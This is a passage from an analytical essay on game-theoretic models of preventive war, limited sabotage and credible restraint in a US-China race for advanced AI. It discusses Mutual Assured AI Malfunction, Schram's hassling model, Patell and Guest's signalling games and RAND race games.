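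In the running example, suppose that A, the leader, is certain to succeed next year and that copying will be fast, which gives B the strongest motive so far. But B thinks the technology may not change the balance of power. In that case B could keep 0.6 of the stake afterwards, because A would again have only an even chance of winning. Given this doubt, B attacks only if it puts the chance that the technology is decisive above about 44 per cent. If copying will be slow, so that B could still get a peaceful settlement even if the technology is decisive, the threshold rises to 67 per cent.

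Nobody has yet seen what a large lead in AI does to the balance between two major powers, so by this reasoning the laggard's motive should be weaker than it was for the bomb. But the motive depends on how far the laggard expects AI to shift that balance, and a leader that announces AI will bring it lasting dominance raises that expectation, whether or not the claim is true.

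## Attacks short of war

In 2007 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that Syria was secretly building, and the two countries did not go to war over it. The models discussed so far leave out such attacks because they assume that any use of force starts a war that settles the whole dispute. A limited attack only slows the rival's programme, but it gives both the leader and the laggard a less destructive way than war to act on the same fears.

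Bas and Coe explain in a footnote why they left limited attacks out of their 2012 model. A limited attack would presumably destroy less than a war, but the attacker might have to repeat it, and it might be more or less likely than a war to succeed. They argue that a state would choose between the two only by comparing their expected losses and effects, and that it would fight for the same reasons either way.

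Attacks short of war have the same motive as preventive wars, but an attack with small losses for the attacker can be worthwhile when a war isn't, so the option changes how often states use force. Faster spread of the leader's AI also affects the two kinds of attack differently.

### What a partly effective strike is worth

The calculation below is only an illustration with the running numbers and does not come from Bas and Coe or the other authors. Suppose the leader can make one strike that permanently cuts the diffusion rate from λ to σλ. A perfect strike has σ = 0 and stops diffusion completely, while a half-effective one has σ = 0.5. If a lead that is sure to last forever counts as 1, a lead that may end at rate λ has a discounted worth of

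D(λ) = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δλ).

At λ = 0.2 this is 0.1/0.28, or 0.36, so the risk of diffusion removes almost two-thirds of the lead's full value. The strike saves D(σλ) − D(λ).

| Diffusion rate λ | Worth of the lead without a strike | Saved by a perfect strike | Saved by a half-effective strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

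A perfect strike saves more the faster the technology spreads. A strike that halves the rate of spread, λ, saves most when λ is about 0.16, because the leader has little to lose when the technology spreads slowly and halving a very fast rate adds little delay. At λ = 0.8, for instance, the average wait grows from 1.25 years to 2.5. Even a strike that cut the rate by 90 per cent would save less as λ rose above about 0.35.

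The effectiveness of a strike on an AI programme would depend on how the laggard is catching up. Destroying data centres would slow a laggard that trains its own models, and would limit how widely it could use a stolen one. It would not erase copies of the weights stored elsewhere or stop spies from taking the next model. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the laggard has a 5 per cent chance each year of succeeding through its own research and a 10 per cent chance by theft. A strike that ended the research but not the theft would save 0.09 of the lead's full value. If the chances were instead 10 per cent for research and 5 per cent for theft, it would save 0.26.

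These figures overstate what a strike would achieve, because the laggard could rebuild its data centres. If it already has the weights and enough computers to run them, a strike can only reduce its use of the weights.

### When a limited attack replaces a war

At λ = 0.2 the leader in the running example starts a war, because war is worth 8 and the best peace only 7.43. A strike that halved λ to 0.1 would raise the value of the best peace to 8.11. The leader would then rather strike than go to war if it lost less than about a tenth of one year's stake by striking. If the effect wore off and the leader had to strike every year, it would have to lose less than a fiftieth of a year's stake each time.

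A strike can replace a war only if it pushes the diffusion rate, λ, below the war threshold of 0.11. That takes a cut of about 45 per cent if λ starts at 0.2, 78 per cent if it starts at 0.5 and 86 per cent if it starts at 0.8. A leader that is willing to fight is therefore more likely to choose a full war when diffusion is fast and hard to stop.

Below the threshold, the leader would never start a war but might still launch a limited attack. When λ = 0.05, halving that rate is worth about half of one year's stake to a leader that already holds everything the laggard can concede. Bas and Coe's model predicts peace in this case, while a model that allows limited attacks predicts some use of force.

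*Hassling* (Schram 2021) makes the general case that low-level force can prevent a larger war. Schram uses "hassling" for limited attacks that weaken a rising state. In his dynamic model, when a state's rise rules out every peaceful bargain, hassling can make one possible again and leave the states better off than war would.

In the earlier example of a one-year shift from 0.9 to 0.5, peace was possible if the laggard stopped partway, at 0.7, but the laggard could not promise to stop. If the leader could hold it there with limited attacks, the promise would not be needed. The leader would gain as long as its total losses from those attacks were less than 0.2 of one year's stake.

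Schram illustrates the argument with Israel's strike on Syria, American operations against Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. Only the strike on Syria ended without a large war, though Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came in 2022, after the article appeared. In Iraq and Ukraine, hassling may have delayed war for years, but it did not remove the reason for it.

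*Hassling as Money Burning* gives a different explanation of why such fighting can prevent a war, even when it does not slow the rising state. If low-level attacks would probably continue even after a big war, the winner would gain less from victory, so the declining state would have less reason to start that war.

### How better hassling can backfire

In *When Deterrence Fails*, a working paper that builds on the hassling model, Schram (2020) finds conditions in which a leader's skill at limited attacks makes its rivals hold out longer, contrary to what the leader might expect.

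In this game the laggard first chooses the size of its programme, t, which the leader sees. The leader can go to war before the programme takes effect, or let it continue but reduce it by h through attacks short of war, called hassling. If the leader doesn't go to war, it offers the laggard a share of the stake. The laggard either accepts or fights, with its original chance of winning plus t − h. Hassling reduces the leader's payoff by h²/F, where F measures how good the leader is at hassling. Some of F is public, because rivals have seen earlier air strikes. The rest is known only to the leader and might include a secret cyberweapon or the leader's willingness to use one.

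If the leader doesn't go to war, its best choice is to cut the programme by F/2, which costs it F/4. It therefore gains F/4 overall, and will tolerate a programme of up to

t = total cost of war + F/4.

Without hassling, the limit would equal the total cost of war. If the laggard knew F exactly, it would build up to the limit, and the leader would get no more than it could have got by fighting. The laggard would get all the benefit of the leader being good at hassling, because it could build a larger programme without provoking a war.

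The laggard doesn't know F exactly, and this can help the leader. Suppose the leader could be either weak or strong at hassling. The laggard can choose a small programme that even a weak leader would tolerate, or a larger one that would make a weak leader go to war. If it chooses the small programme, a strong leader benefits from its caution.

Schram shows two ways in which a public improvement in hassling can remove this advantage. The first is by making the leader more predictable. In his example, the two types are equally likely, and war would cost the two sides 0.5 in total. F is 0.5 for a weak leader and 1.0 for a strong one, so the laggard cautiously builds a programme of 0.625, and a strong leader's payoff is 0.525. If F rises to 0.8 for the weak leader and 1.1 for the strong one, the two types become more alike. The laggard then builds 0.7, and the strong leader's payoff falls to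 0.475. The weak leader gets 0.4 in both cases, the same as from war.

In the second case, the improvement makes the laggard willing to risk war. The leader has an 80 per cent chance of being strong. When F is 0.5 for a weak leader and 0.7 for a strong one, the laggard again builds 0.625 and there is no war. If F rises to 0.6 for a weak leader and 1.3 for a strong one, the laggard has so much more to gain against a strong leader that it builds 0.825. A weak leader goes to war over a programme of that size, so the chance of war rises from zero to 20 per cent.

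Schram proves that these are the only two ways in which better public hassling ability can hurt the leader in his model. It can also help the leader, because a laggard would have little reason to pay for an expensive programme if the leader could destroy any programme at almost no cost. But he thinks that ability would be hard to achieve, because some states will bear huge costs to get a weapon and others will find ways to protect their programmes.

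He uses the second mechanism to explain Iraq's behaviour before 2003. In 1998, after Iraq had turned weapons inspectors away, the United States bombed Iraqi weapons sites for four days. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike, and that he had worried more about Iran learning of Iraq's weaknesses. An adviser had also told him before the war that the Americans would prefer air strikes to sending troops. On this reading, American skill at bombing made an invasion look unlikely and encouraged Saddam to keep the inspectors out.

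This explains Iraq's years of refusing inspections better than it explains the war, which came after Iraq had let the inspectors back in. The case also fits the model imperfectly, because Iraq's visible "investment" was its refusal of inspections, not a weapons programme. Schram acknowledges that nobody can know what Saddam would have done if the United States had been worse at precision strikes.

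### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for using limited attacks to control an AI race is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the project.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival's survival is at risk if the leading state loses control of its AI, or if it keeps control and the AI is powerful enough. The paper therefore expects the rival to act before the project succeeds, first with covert sabotage and, if that fails, with open cyberattacks or physical strikes. When every state expects this, none should dare to try for a monopoly. The paper compares the result to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

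*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar "Threat of Sabotage" regime and suggests it may arise by default. It cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states sabotage programmes they fear, but in each case the sabotage was essentially one-sided, so they provide little evidence about whether a mutual threat would be stable.

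In the terms of the earlier models, MAIM mainly concerns the laggard's motive. If each state's share again follows the balance of power, the laggard loses 0.4 of the stake a year until it catches up. Stopping a leader about to succeed is therefore worth 4 × D(λ) years of the whole stake to the laggard, which is 2.8 at λ = 0.05, 1.4 at λ = 0.2 and 0.5 at λ = 0.8. The fear behind MAIM is greatest if a lead would be permanent, so the proposal's own measures against the spread of AI could increase that fear if they also held back a rival state.

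Fast copying would not remove the other fear, that the leader might lose control of its AI. A laggard that expected an uncontrolled system to endanger everyone would want to stop the system even if it could have its own copy a month later.

Schram's model suggests that starting with mild sabotage could backfire. A state may build more if it knows its rival can respond with something less than war, because it expects delays at worst. The threat of sabotage deters best when a programme is expensive and sabotage is cheap and reliable. Leading AI projects are expensive, but it is much less clear that a rival could reliably stop one.

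### The critics

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, replied to the proposal within days. All three work at RAND, an American research organisation. In a later essay, Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats their main objections:

- Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible.
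- Neither could judge the other's progress well enough to justify starting a war, and no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack.
- A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could block it, so the threat might encourage states to hurry.
- Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and a misreading could start a war.

The first objection applies much more to physical strikes than to covert sabotage, which might need to reach only one project. But a threat limited to sabotage would be weaker, because the target could repair the damage and continue. The second objection applies at every level of escalation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also focuses on how well rivals can see each other's progress, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* makes enough visibility on each side a condition of stability. Wildeford is sceptical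 of the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, six months after the proposal. They expect capable states to threaten sabotage whenever a rival's AI project seems to endanger their survival, and they see MAIM as a way to turn those threats into stable deterrence. If they are right that states would make such threats anyway, rejecting MAIM as a doctrine would not remove the danger of sabotage. But that does not show that the deterrence would work, and states could still misjudge when to carry out their threats.

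Mazarr doubts that the impulse exists. He writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and that Chinese experts, according to most reports, see a gradual competition with no moment of decisive defeat. He also expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, so no single step would give one state lasting dominance.

Gradual change makes war less likely in the bargaining models, but it does less to prevent sabotage. In Schram's game, the first bit of hassling has almost no downside for the leader, so the leader uses it to cut back even a small rival programme. If Mazarr is right about the pace of AI, a long period of low-level sabotage is more likely than war.

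### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, gather better intelligence on other countries' programmes, and disperse, hide and harden its own AI systems to protect them from attack. He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, because nuclear deterrence rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM depends on a constant threat to attack first.

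*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, also recommends resilience. It treats the belief that the first state to build human-level AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage as a danger in itself, because that belief drives an all-out race. The strategy aims to make the American AI industry able to survive an attack and to prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than to win the race or slow it.

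Resilience lowers the value of a limited attack. In the strike example, a perfect strike is worth 2.6 years of the whole stake to the leader if λ is 0.2, and a half-effective one is worth 0.7. If λ is 0.8, the value falls from 3.5 to 0.4. But an attacker that can no longer slow its rival enough with a limited strike might go to war instead. At λ = 0.2, the leader would prefer war if a strike cut the diffusion rate by only 30 per cent. *Against racing to AGI*, which favours deterrence over racing, raises a similar concern about MAIM. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of ballistic missile attack, which the paper calls dangerously unstable.

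To avoid this, resilience also has to make a full war less attractive. If the prospect of retaliation raised each side's cost of war from 0.1 to 0.15 a year, the leader in the example would not go to war at λ = 0.2. Mazarr wants the United States to preserve its ability to retaliate with a wide range of tools, so his version of resilience addresses both kinds of attack.

Mazarr also wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States to show that it would not use new AI capabilities to subjugate others. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

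## A leader that cannot promise restraint: two games about AI

A state that expects overwhelming power can promise restraint now and break the promise later at little risk. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest ask what would make such a promise believable. They adapt a 1997 game by Fearon in which a state shows that it is willing to fight if challenged. In their version, the leader, A, must instead show that it would hold back. A may soon gain decisive power over the laggard, B, which must decide beforehand whether to attack. B's fear resembles the laggard's in Bas and Coe's model, but here A cannot prevent an attack by offering B a larger share of the stake. It can only try to convince B that it won't abuse its power.

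### What the leader might gain

Patell and Guest use "decisive strategic advantage" to mean an advantage that extends "across all levers of power" and lasts indefinitely, which is more than a high chance of winning a war. In the running example, a leader with a 0.9 chance of victory still bears the cost of war and loses its lead when the laggard catches up. A decisive advantage would bring its chance of victory close to 1, reduce its cost of war to almost nothing and let it keep the laggard from ever catching up.

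Experts disagree about whether AI could give any state such an advantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the case that it could. Once one side automates AI research, each better system would help build the next, so a small lead could grow quickly. That side could then interfere with its rivals' AI programmes while building an economic and eventually a military advantage.

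Patell and Guest are more doubtful. A nuclear-armed rival could retaliate, so the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. They cite a forthcoming analysis in which Coates concludes that these conditions make a decisive advantage unlikely.

B may still attack if it wrongly believes that A is about to gain one. In the podcast episode RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger points out that the whole contest is about expectations of the future, which leaves a lot of room for misunderstanding. B may also mistake a company's power for its government's. Patell and Guest mention AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the private company DeepMind, which Chinese military researchers treated as a sign of American state power. Rivals could therefore come to fear a government because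 of a company's model that it doesn't control.

### The tying-hands game

In the main game, A is one of two types. A restrained leader would gain nothing by dominating B, and an aggressive one would gain V_D. A knows its own type, while B knows only how likely each type is. The game has three steps:

1. A chooses a penalty, m, that it will suffer if it later uses its advantage against B. It might, for example, stake its reputation on a public promise.
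2. B sees the penalty and either attacks, which ends the game, or waits.
3. If B waits, A gains a decisive advantage and either uses it or holds back.

Fearon calls this kind of signal "tying hands", because A suffers the penalty only if it breaks its word.

| Outcome | Payoff to the leader | Payoff to the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −c | −c |
| A uses its advantage | V_D − m if aggressive, −m if restrained | −V_B |
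| A holds back | 0 | 0 |

In the running example, suppose the two states would otherwise split the stake evenly, for 5 each. A war at even odds would leave each with 4, so c is 1. If A took everything, it would gain 5 and B would lose 5, so V_D and V_B are both 5.

If A accepts no penalty, B attacks when it puts the chance that A would abuse its advantage above c/V_B, or 20 per cent. That chance is the product of three others: that a decisive advantage is possible, that A is on course to get it, and that A would want to abuse it. If B puts each of these at 50 per cent, the combined chance is about 13 per cent and B waits without any reassurance. At 60 per cent each it is 22 per cent, and B attacks. A state that feared for its survival would attack at a lower risk. If B counted the loss as 50 instead of 5, it would attack at any risk above 2 per cent.

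If A accepts a penalty of 5 or more, an aggressive leader no longer gains by using its advantage, so B can safely wait. Both types accept the penalty because B would attack if they refused. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium because both types act alike, so B doesn't learn which one it faces. B doesn't need to know, since neither type will use the advantage. Patell and Guest prove that this equilibrium exists if and only if m is at least V_D.

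B would do better if only restrained leaders accepted the penalty, because it could then tell the two types apart. The basic game has no such separating equilibrium. If B attacked every leader that refused the penalty, an aggressive leader would lose 1 by refusing and nothing by accepting and then holding back, so it would accept too.

In practice, it is hard to make the penalty large enough. A public promise works only if somebody punishes the leader for breaking it. Voters may not want to punish a government for breaking its word to a foreign adversary, especially if their own country gains. Other states usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage may no longer care about those. Patell and Guest think the damage to its reputation would still matter, though probably not enough to make the promise credible.

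### Costs paid in advance

A could instead give up something now that it can never recover. In many signalling games, such a sunk cost works because only a sincere player is willing to bear it. It fails here because the aggressive leader gains more from being left alone. A restrained leader would give up as much as 1 to avoid a war that lowers its payoff by 1. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 6, since it avoids the same war and then gains 5 from its advantage. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive leader from making it is more than the restrained one would accept.

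The payment also doesn't change A's later behaviour, because an aggressive leader still gains 5 by using its advantage after paying. Costs that A is certain to pay in the future, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base, don't change it either, for the same reason.

A fourth kind of signal, a reducible cost, does work. A pays up front and gets the payment back if it shows restraint. Patell and Guest find that this signal has the same pooling equilibrium as a penalty, so the cost too has to be at least V_D. It doesn't depend on angry voters or on other states keeping some leverage. Their example is escrow, in which A hands assets to a third party and forfeits them if it breaks its promise.

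In the running example, the deposit would have to be worth five years of the whole stake and keep its value. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. If the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, A could wait until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips, which A could place in a country it doesn't control and keep using remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if A broke its promise. A state with a decisive advantage might take them back by force, but it would then have to attack two targets at once.

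### Making the advantage unusable

A foreclosure guarantee is a step A takes now that makes it very difficult or impossible for A to threaten B's survival later. If B could be sure A had taken that step, A would need no penalty. A might build AI systems that lack the most dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or systems that refuse to use those abilities no matter who asks. It might also build "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, an idea Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler.

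None of this is possible yet. Developers cannot reliably make AI systems refuse requests, and an AI system without weapons skills could still do research that leads to new weapons. It could also help build a successor without those limits. B would also have to check that the systems it knows about work as A describes them, and that A has no secret ones.

Diffusion makes the checking harder. A may not want B to examine its systems closely, because B could learn how to build them. Anyone who has a model's weights can easily undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A would therefore have to prove that it hadn't altered its own copy, and a thief could remove the limits from a stolen one.

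For the near term, Patell and Guest propose more modest measures. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI systems should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more say before a first strike. They expect each measure to be too weak alone but think several together might reassure a rival that is only moderately worried. Some measures could alarm the rival instead, because new rules for AI-designed weapons could be taken as a sign that such weapons are coming.

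### How diffusion changes the promise

In the basic game, an aggressive leader that leaves its advantage unused is no worse off than before. Patell and Guest then add a loss, r, that an aggressive leader suffers by holding back. They attribute this loss to diffusion. If A doesn't use its advantage, B might develop powerful AI of its own, which would erase the advantage and could make the competition more unstable.

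The game has no diffusion rate, but r can stand for the chance that B catches up multiplied by how bad A thinks that would be. If an aggressive leader counts B catching up as a loss of 10, r = 1 means a 10 per cent chance of it and r = 4 means a 40 per cent chance.

An aggressive leader now loses r by holding back and gets V_D − m by using its advantage. It holds back only if

m ≥ V_D + r.

With V_D = 5, the necessary penalty rises from 6 to 9 as r goes from 1 to 4. The faster an aggressive leader expects its technology to spread, the larger the penalty needed to stop it from using the technology while it is ahead.

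An aggressive leader may also refuse the penalty. B then attacks, which lowers A's payoff by 1. If r is greater than 1, the leader would rather fight now than accept the penalty and let B catch up. Restrained leaders still accept, so B can tell the two types apart. Patell and Guest show that this separating equilibrium requires r to be at least c and the penalty to be at least V_D + c, which is 6 here.

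Honest signalling doesn't bring peace, however, because B attacks every leader that refuses the penalty. If a third of leaders are aggressive, the chance of war is one in three. When r is below 1, a large enough penalty could prevent war with both types. The aggressive leader would be less willing to fight a more destructive war. If each side lost 4 in a war, both types would accept a penalty of 9 even at r = 4, and there would be no war.

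This result also assumes that a restrained leader has no such fear of B catching up. Patell and Guest say that both types presumably worry about it to some extent and that an aggressive leader may worry more. If a restrained leader were just as afraid, it too would refuse to bind itself, and B would learn nothing from a refusal.

In the same paper, Patell and Guest also make a point that suggests the opposite effect. B may expect A's advantage to be temporary, because B will either catch up in AI or gain other strengths. A's promise then only has to hold until that happens, so faster diffusion makes restraint easier to promise.

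The shorter wait matters most if B trusts the current leader but not its successors. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem. Governments and the people in them change, especially when great power comes within reach. In Patell and Guest's version, a restrained leader has some chance p of turning aggressive before it gains the advantage. B then waits only if p is at most c/V_B, which is again 20 per cent with these numbers.

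The problem can be extended, though they don't do this, to an advantage that lasts until B catches up. Suppose that each year a restrained leader has a 2 per cent chance of turning aggressive and abusing its power. If B's yearly chance of catching up, λ, is 0.05, the chance that the abuse comes first is 29 per cent, and B attacks. If λ is 0.2, that chance is 9 per cent, and B waits. The calculation does not account for B caring less about a loss many years away, so it somewhat overstates B's reason to attack.

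A type shift is dangerous only if the penalty is too small to restrain the leader once it has changed. At r = 4, a penalty of 6 is enough to make aggressive leaders reveal themselves. But a leader that accepted this penalty and later turned aggressive would lose 1 by using its advantage and 4 by holding back, so it would use the advantage. The penalty would have to be 9 to prevent that.

Faster diffusion therefore helps if B mainly worries about who will govern A in ten years, but it does harm if B already suspects that A is aggressive, because it gives an aggressive leader more reason to act before its advantage disappears.

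### RAND's race games

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at RAND, model an earlier stage, in which neither country has the decisive technology and each chooses how fast to pursue it. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the paper as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

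If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than half. The first country gets G1 and the second gets G2. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost H, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control of the AI and conflict between great powers. Both countries accelerate, whatever the other does, if

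(0.5 − x)(G1 − G2) > H.

The left side is what a country gains, on average, by accelerating while the other doesn't. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, x is 0.25 and H is 1. A country that accelerates alone gains 2 on average, which is more than the 1 it loses through H, so both accelerate and each can expect 5. If both had kept to the baseline pace, each could have expected 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players end up worse off when each follows its own interest.

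If H is 3 instead, each country prefers the baseline pace as long as the other keeps to it, and accelerates only if it expects the other to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the real race is like this and call it a trust dilemma. In their view, if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, then racing for it also risks a great-power war and loss of control. The two papers differ mainly over how large that risk is compared with the prize.

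Neither country in the RAND game can attack the other, and war appears only as part of H. The game has no diffusion rate, but G2 includes what the second country gets by adopting the first one's AGI. If faster diffusion raised G2 from 2 to 7, accelerating alone would be worth only 0.75 more, which is less than the cost of 1, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game. Faster diffusion makes an aggressive leader harder to restrain in Patell and Guest's game, but in the RAND game it makes racing less attractive because coming second is less of a loss.

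Abraham and colleagues don't work out this effect, but they list treating development and diffusion separately as a possible extension. They note that the United States may be concentrating on building the best models while China concentrates on spreading models through its economy. They also assume that the countries agree on the size of the risks, though two rivals may disagree.

In another version, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, and receive smaller returns from AI progress in the meantime. Suppose each country sticks to one pace and the first example's numbers apply. If the chance that AGI arrives in any round is 10 per cent, both can keep to the baseline if doing so returns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference must be at least 1. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does.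 This threat works best when AGI seems far off, because the punishment would last longer.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* adds the possibility of secret cheating. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, then repeatedly chooses to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat. A state that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that it is complying. Verification also becomes less effective as AGI approaches, because little time remains to punish a cheat. By then, only penalties that apply after AGI arrives can still deter cheating. Patell and Guest's escrow would be such a penalty if the leader couldn't take the deposit back.

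*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) does include attacks. In its first game between the United States and China, cooperation gives both countries the most economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant strategy and both choose it. Later games add AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. In Abraham and colleagues' game, by contrast, repeated play can help the two countries cooperate.

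Root's last version adds dangers that build up for both countries, including misuse, AI that doesn't do what its makers intend, and proliferation. These can give both countries a reason to cooperate to prevent the spread of AGI. Its spread is therefore a danger to both rivals, whereas in the bargaining models diffusion is a loss to one and a gain to the other. RAND's summary of the paper doesn't mention a rate at which one country catches up with the other.

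These games all assume that states calculate their best move, but RAND has also begun running a game with human players, called Breakwater. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes the game's purpose as finding out when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI programme.

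## How likely a preventive attack over AI is thought to be

The models and games show when an attack would be worthwhile, using numbers that nobody has measured for AI. Whether leaders would attack is a matter of judgement. The fullest assessment is a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash 2025). Burdette and Demelash leave aside whether AGI is technically close and ask how continued rapid progress would affect international stability. They work through three scenarios in which preventive pressures could lead to war, and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

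The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, again puts the probability of war low but makes the comparison for preventive attacks in general. A strike on a data centre that both sides contained would be an attack without a war, so a low probability of war doesn't imply an equally low probability of attack.

### Four variables

Clark (2025) quotes the RAND framework's four variables in his newsletter on AI research (*Import AI 430*). Each has a rough counterpart in the bargaining models.

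| Variable in the RAND framework | Counterpart in the models |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in the balance of power | Size of the power shift, the diffusion rate λ, and how long the shift lasts |
| How well preventive action would work | How far an attack lowers λ, and how long a defeat keeps the rival down |
| What preventive action would cost | The costs of war, cA and cB |
| How inevitable conflict with the rival seems | What the declining state can expect from peace after the shift |

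The last variable covers both armed conflict and excessive demands by a stronger rival, consistent with Fearon's point that fear of a bad peace can be reason enough to fight.

According to the RAND report, leaders might go to war only if they believed that AGI was about to shift power irrevocably, that the shift would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could prevent the shift without escalating to a general war. A leader could easily believe the first two and doubt the third, which helps explain why the overall probability of war is low.

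### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

The models give some support to the view that a leader is more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a laggard is to attack. In the running example, the leader attacks once its rival's yearly chance of success passes 11 per cent. The laggard attacks only once that chance passes 17 or 33 per cent, depending on the speed of copying. The leader also knows what its AI can do, while the laggard has to guess.

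These thresholds depend on invented numbers, but there is another reason to expect restraint from the lagging country. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a set of essays for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one, Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first. It could expect to use the technology better, and would concentrate on spying. An attack would then destroy the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

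In the models, the danger under this strategy comes from the leader, which has more reason to attack while it is still ahead if it knows its rival is waiting to copy. Mueller thinks a state that had developed AGI might find preventive attack appealing for this reason.

### Why a lasting advantage raises the danger

The RAND report finds that an attack is most likely if leaders expect "rapid changes and durable first-mover advantages". A durable advantage means rivals catch up slowly, if at all. This seems to conflict with Bas and Coe's result that a leader has the strongest motive for war when its rival will catch up quickly.

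Part of the answer is that the two findings apply to different states. A lasting lead worries the lagging state most, and that state gains most from sabotage when it would be slow to catch up.

The leader can also have a reason to attack if its lead is fragile at first but later becomes permanent. Suppose the laggard has a 20 per cent chance of catching up each year, but can never catch up if it fails for three years, perhaps because the leader's AI is by then improving itself. The table compares this with the original case, in which the laggard can catch up at any time. Values are in years of holding the whole stake, and the last row leaves out the leader's own losses from the strike.

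| | Laggard can always catch up | Lead becomes permanent after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's best peace | 7.43 | 8.39 |
| Leader's value of war | 8 | 8 |
| Gain from a strike that stops the laggard for three years | 0.70 | 1.61 |

If the leader expects that its lead can become permanent, a full war becomes less attractive to it and a limited attack more attractive. The leader would rather stay at peace than fight a full war, because it has about an even chance of getting through the three years. But a strike that gains three years is worth more than twice as much as it would be if the lead could not become permanent.

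Whether an early lead in AGI would last is an open question. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing temporary gains from self-reinforcing advantages, and raises the possibility that AGI, unlike earlier general-purpose technologies, might let a leader turn an early advantage into economic dominance.

Clark uses "diffusion" for the spread of AI through a country's own economy and armed forces, whereas the diffusion rate in the models is the speed at which the laggard copies the leader. If diffusion in his sense is slow, he writes, the risk of preventive attack falls because other states feel they have time to catch up. In the models, slow adoption by the leader delays or shrinks the power shift, while slow copying by the laggard makes the leader's advantage last longer. Better protection of model weights would slow the copying but not the leader's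 own adoption.

Adoption may be slow. Mueller assumes that integrating AGI widely into major economies and armed forces would take more than a few years. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security experts, who often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

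### The nuclear objection

Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, gives the broadest reason to expect peace. In his 2025 essay in the RAND collection, he argues that AGI is very unlikely to end nuclear-armed states' ability to destroy each other's cities. If he is right, the power shift between them will be small and war between them will remain enormously destructive.

To escape retaliation, a state with AGI would need to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or build a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. Fearon therefore doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of success. A missile defence would face decoys and missiles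 that change course unpredictably, and the rival could instead smuggle bombs into the country.

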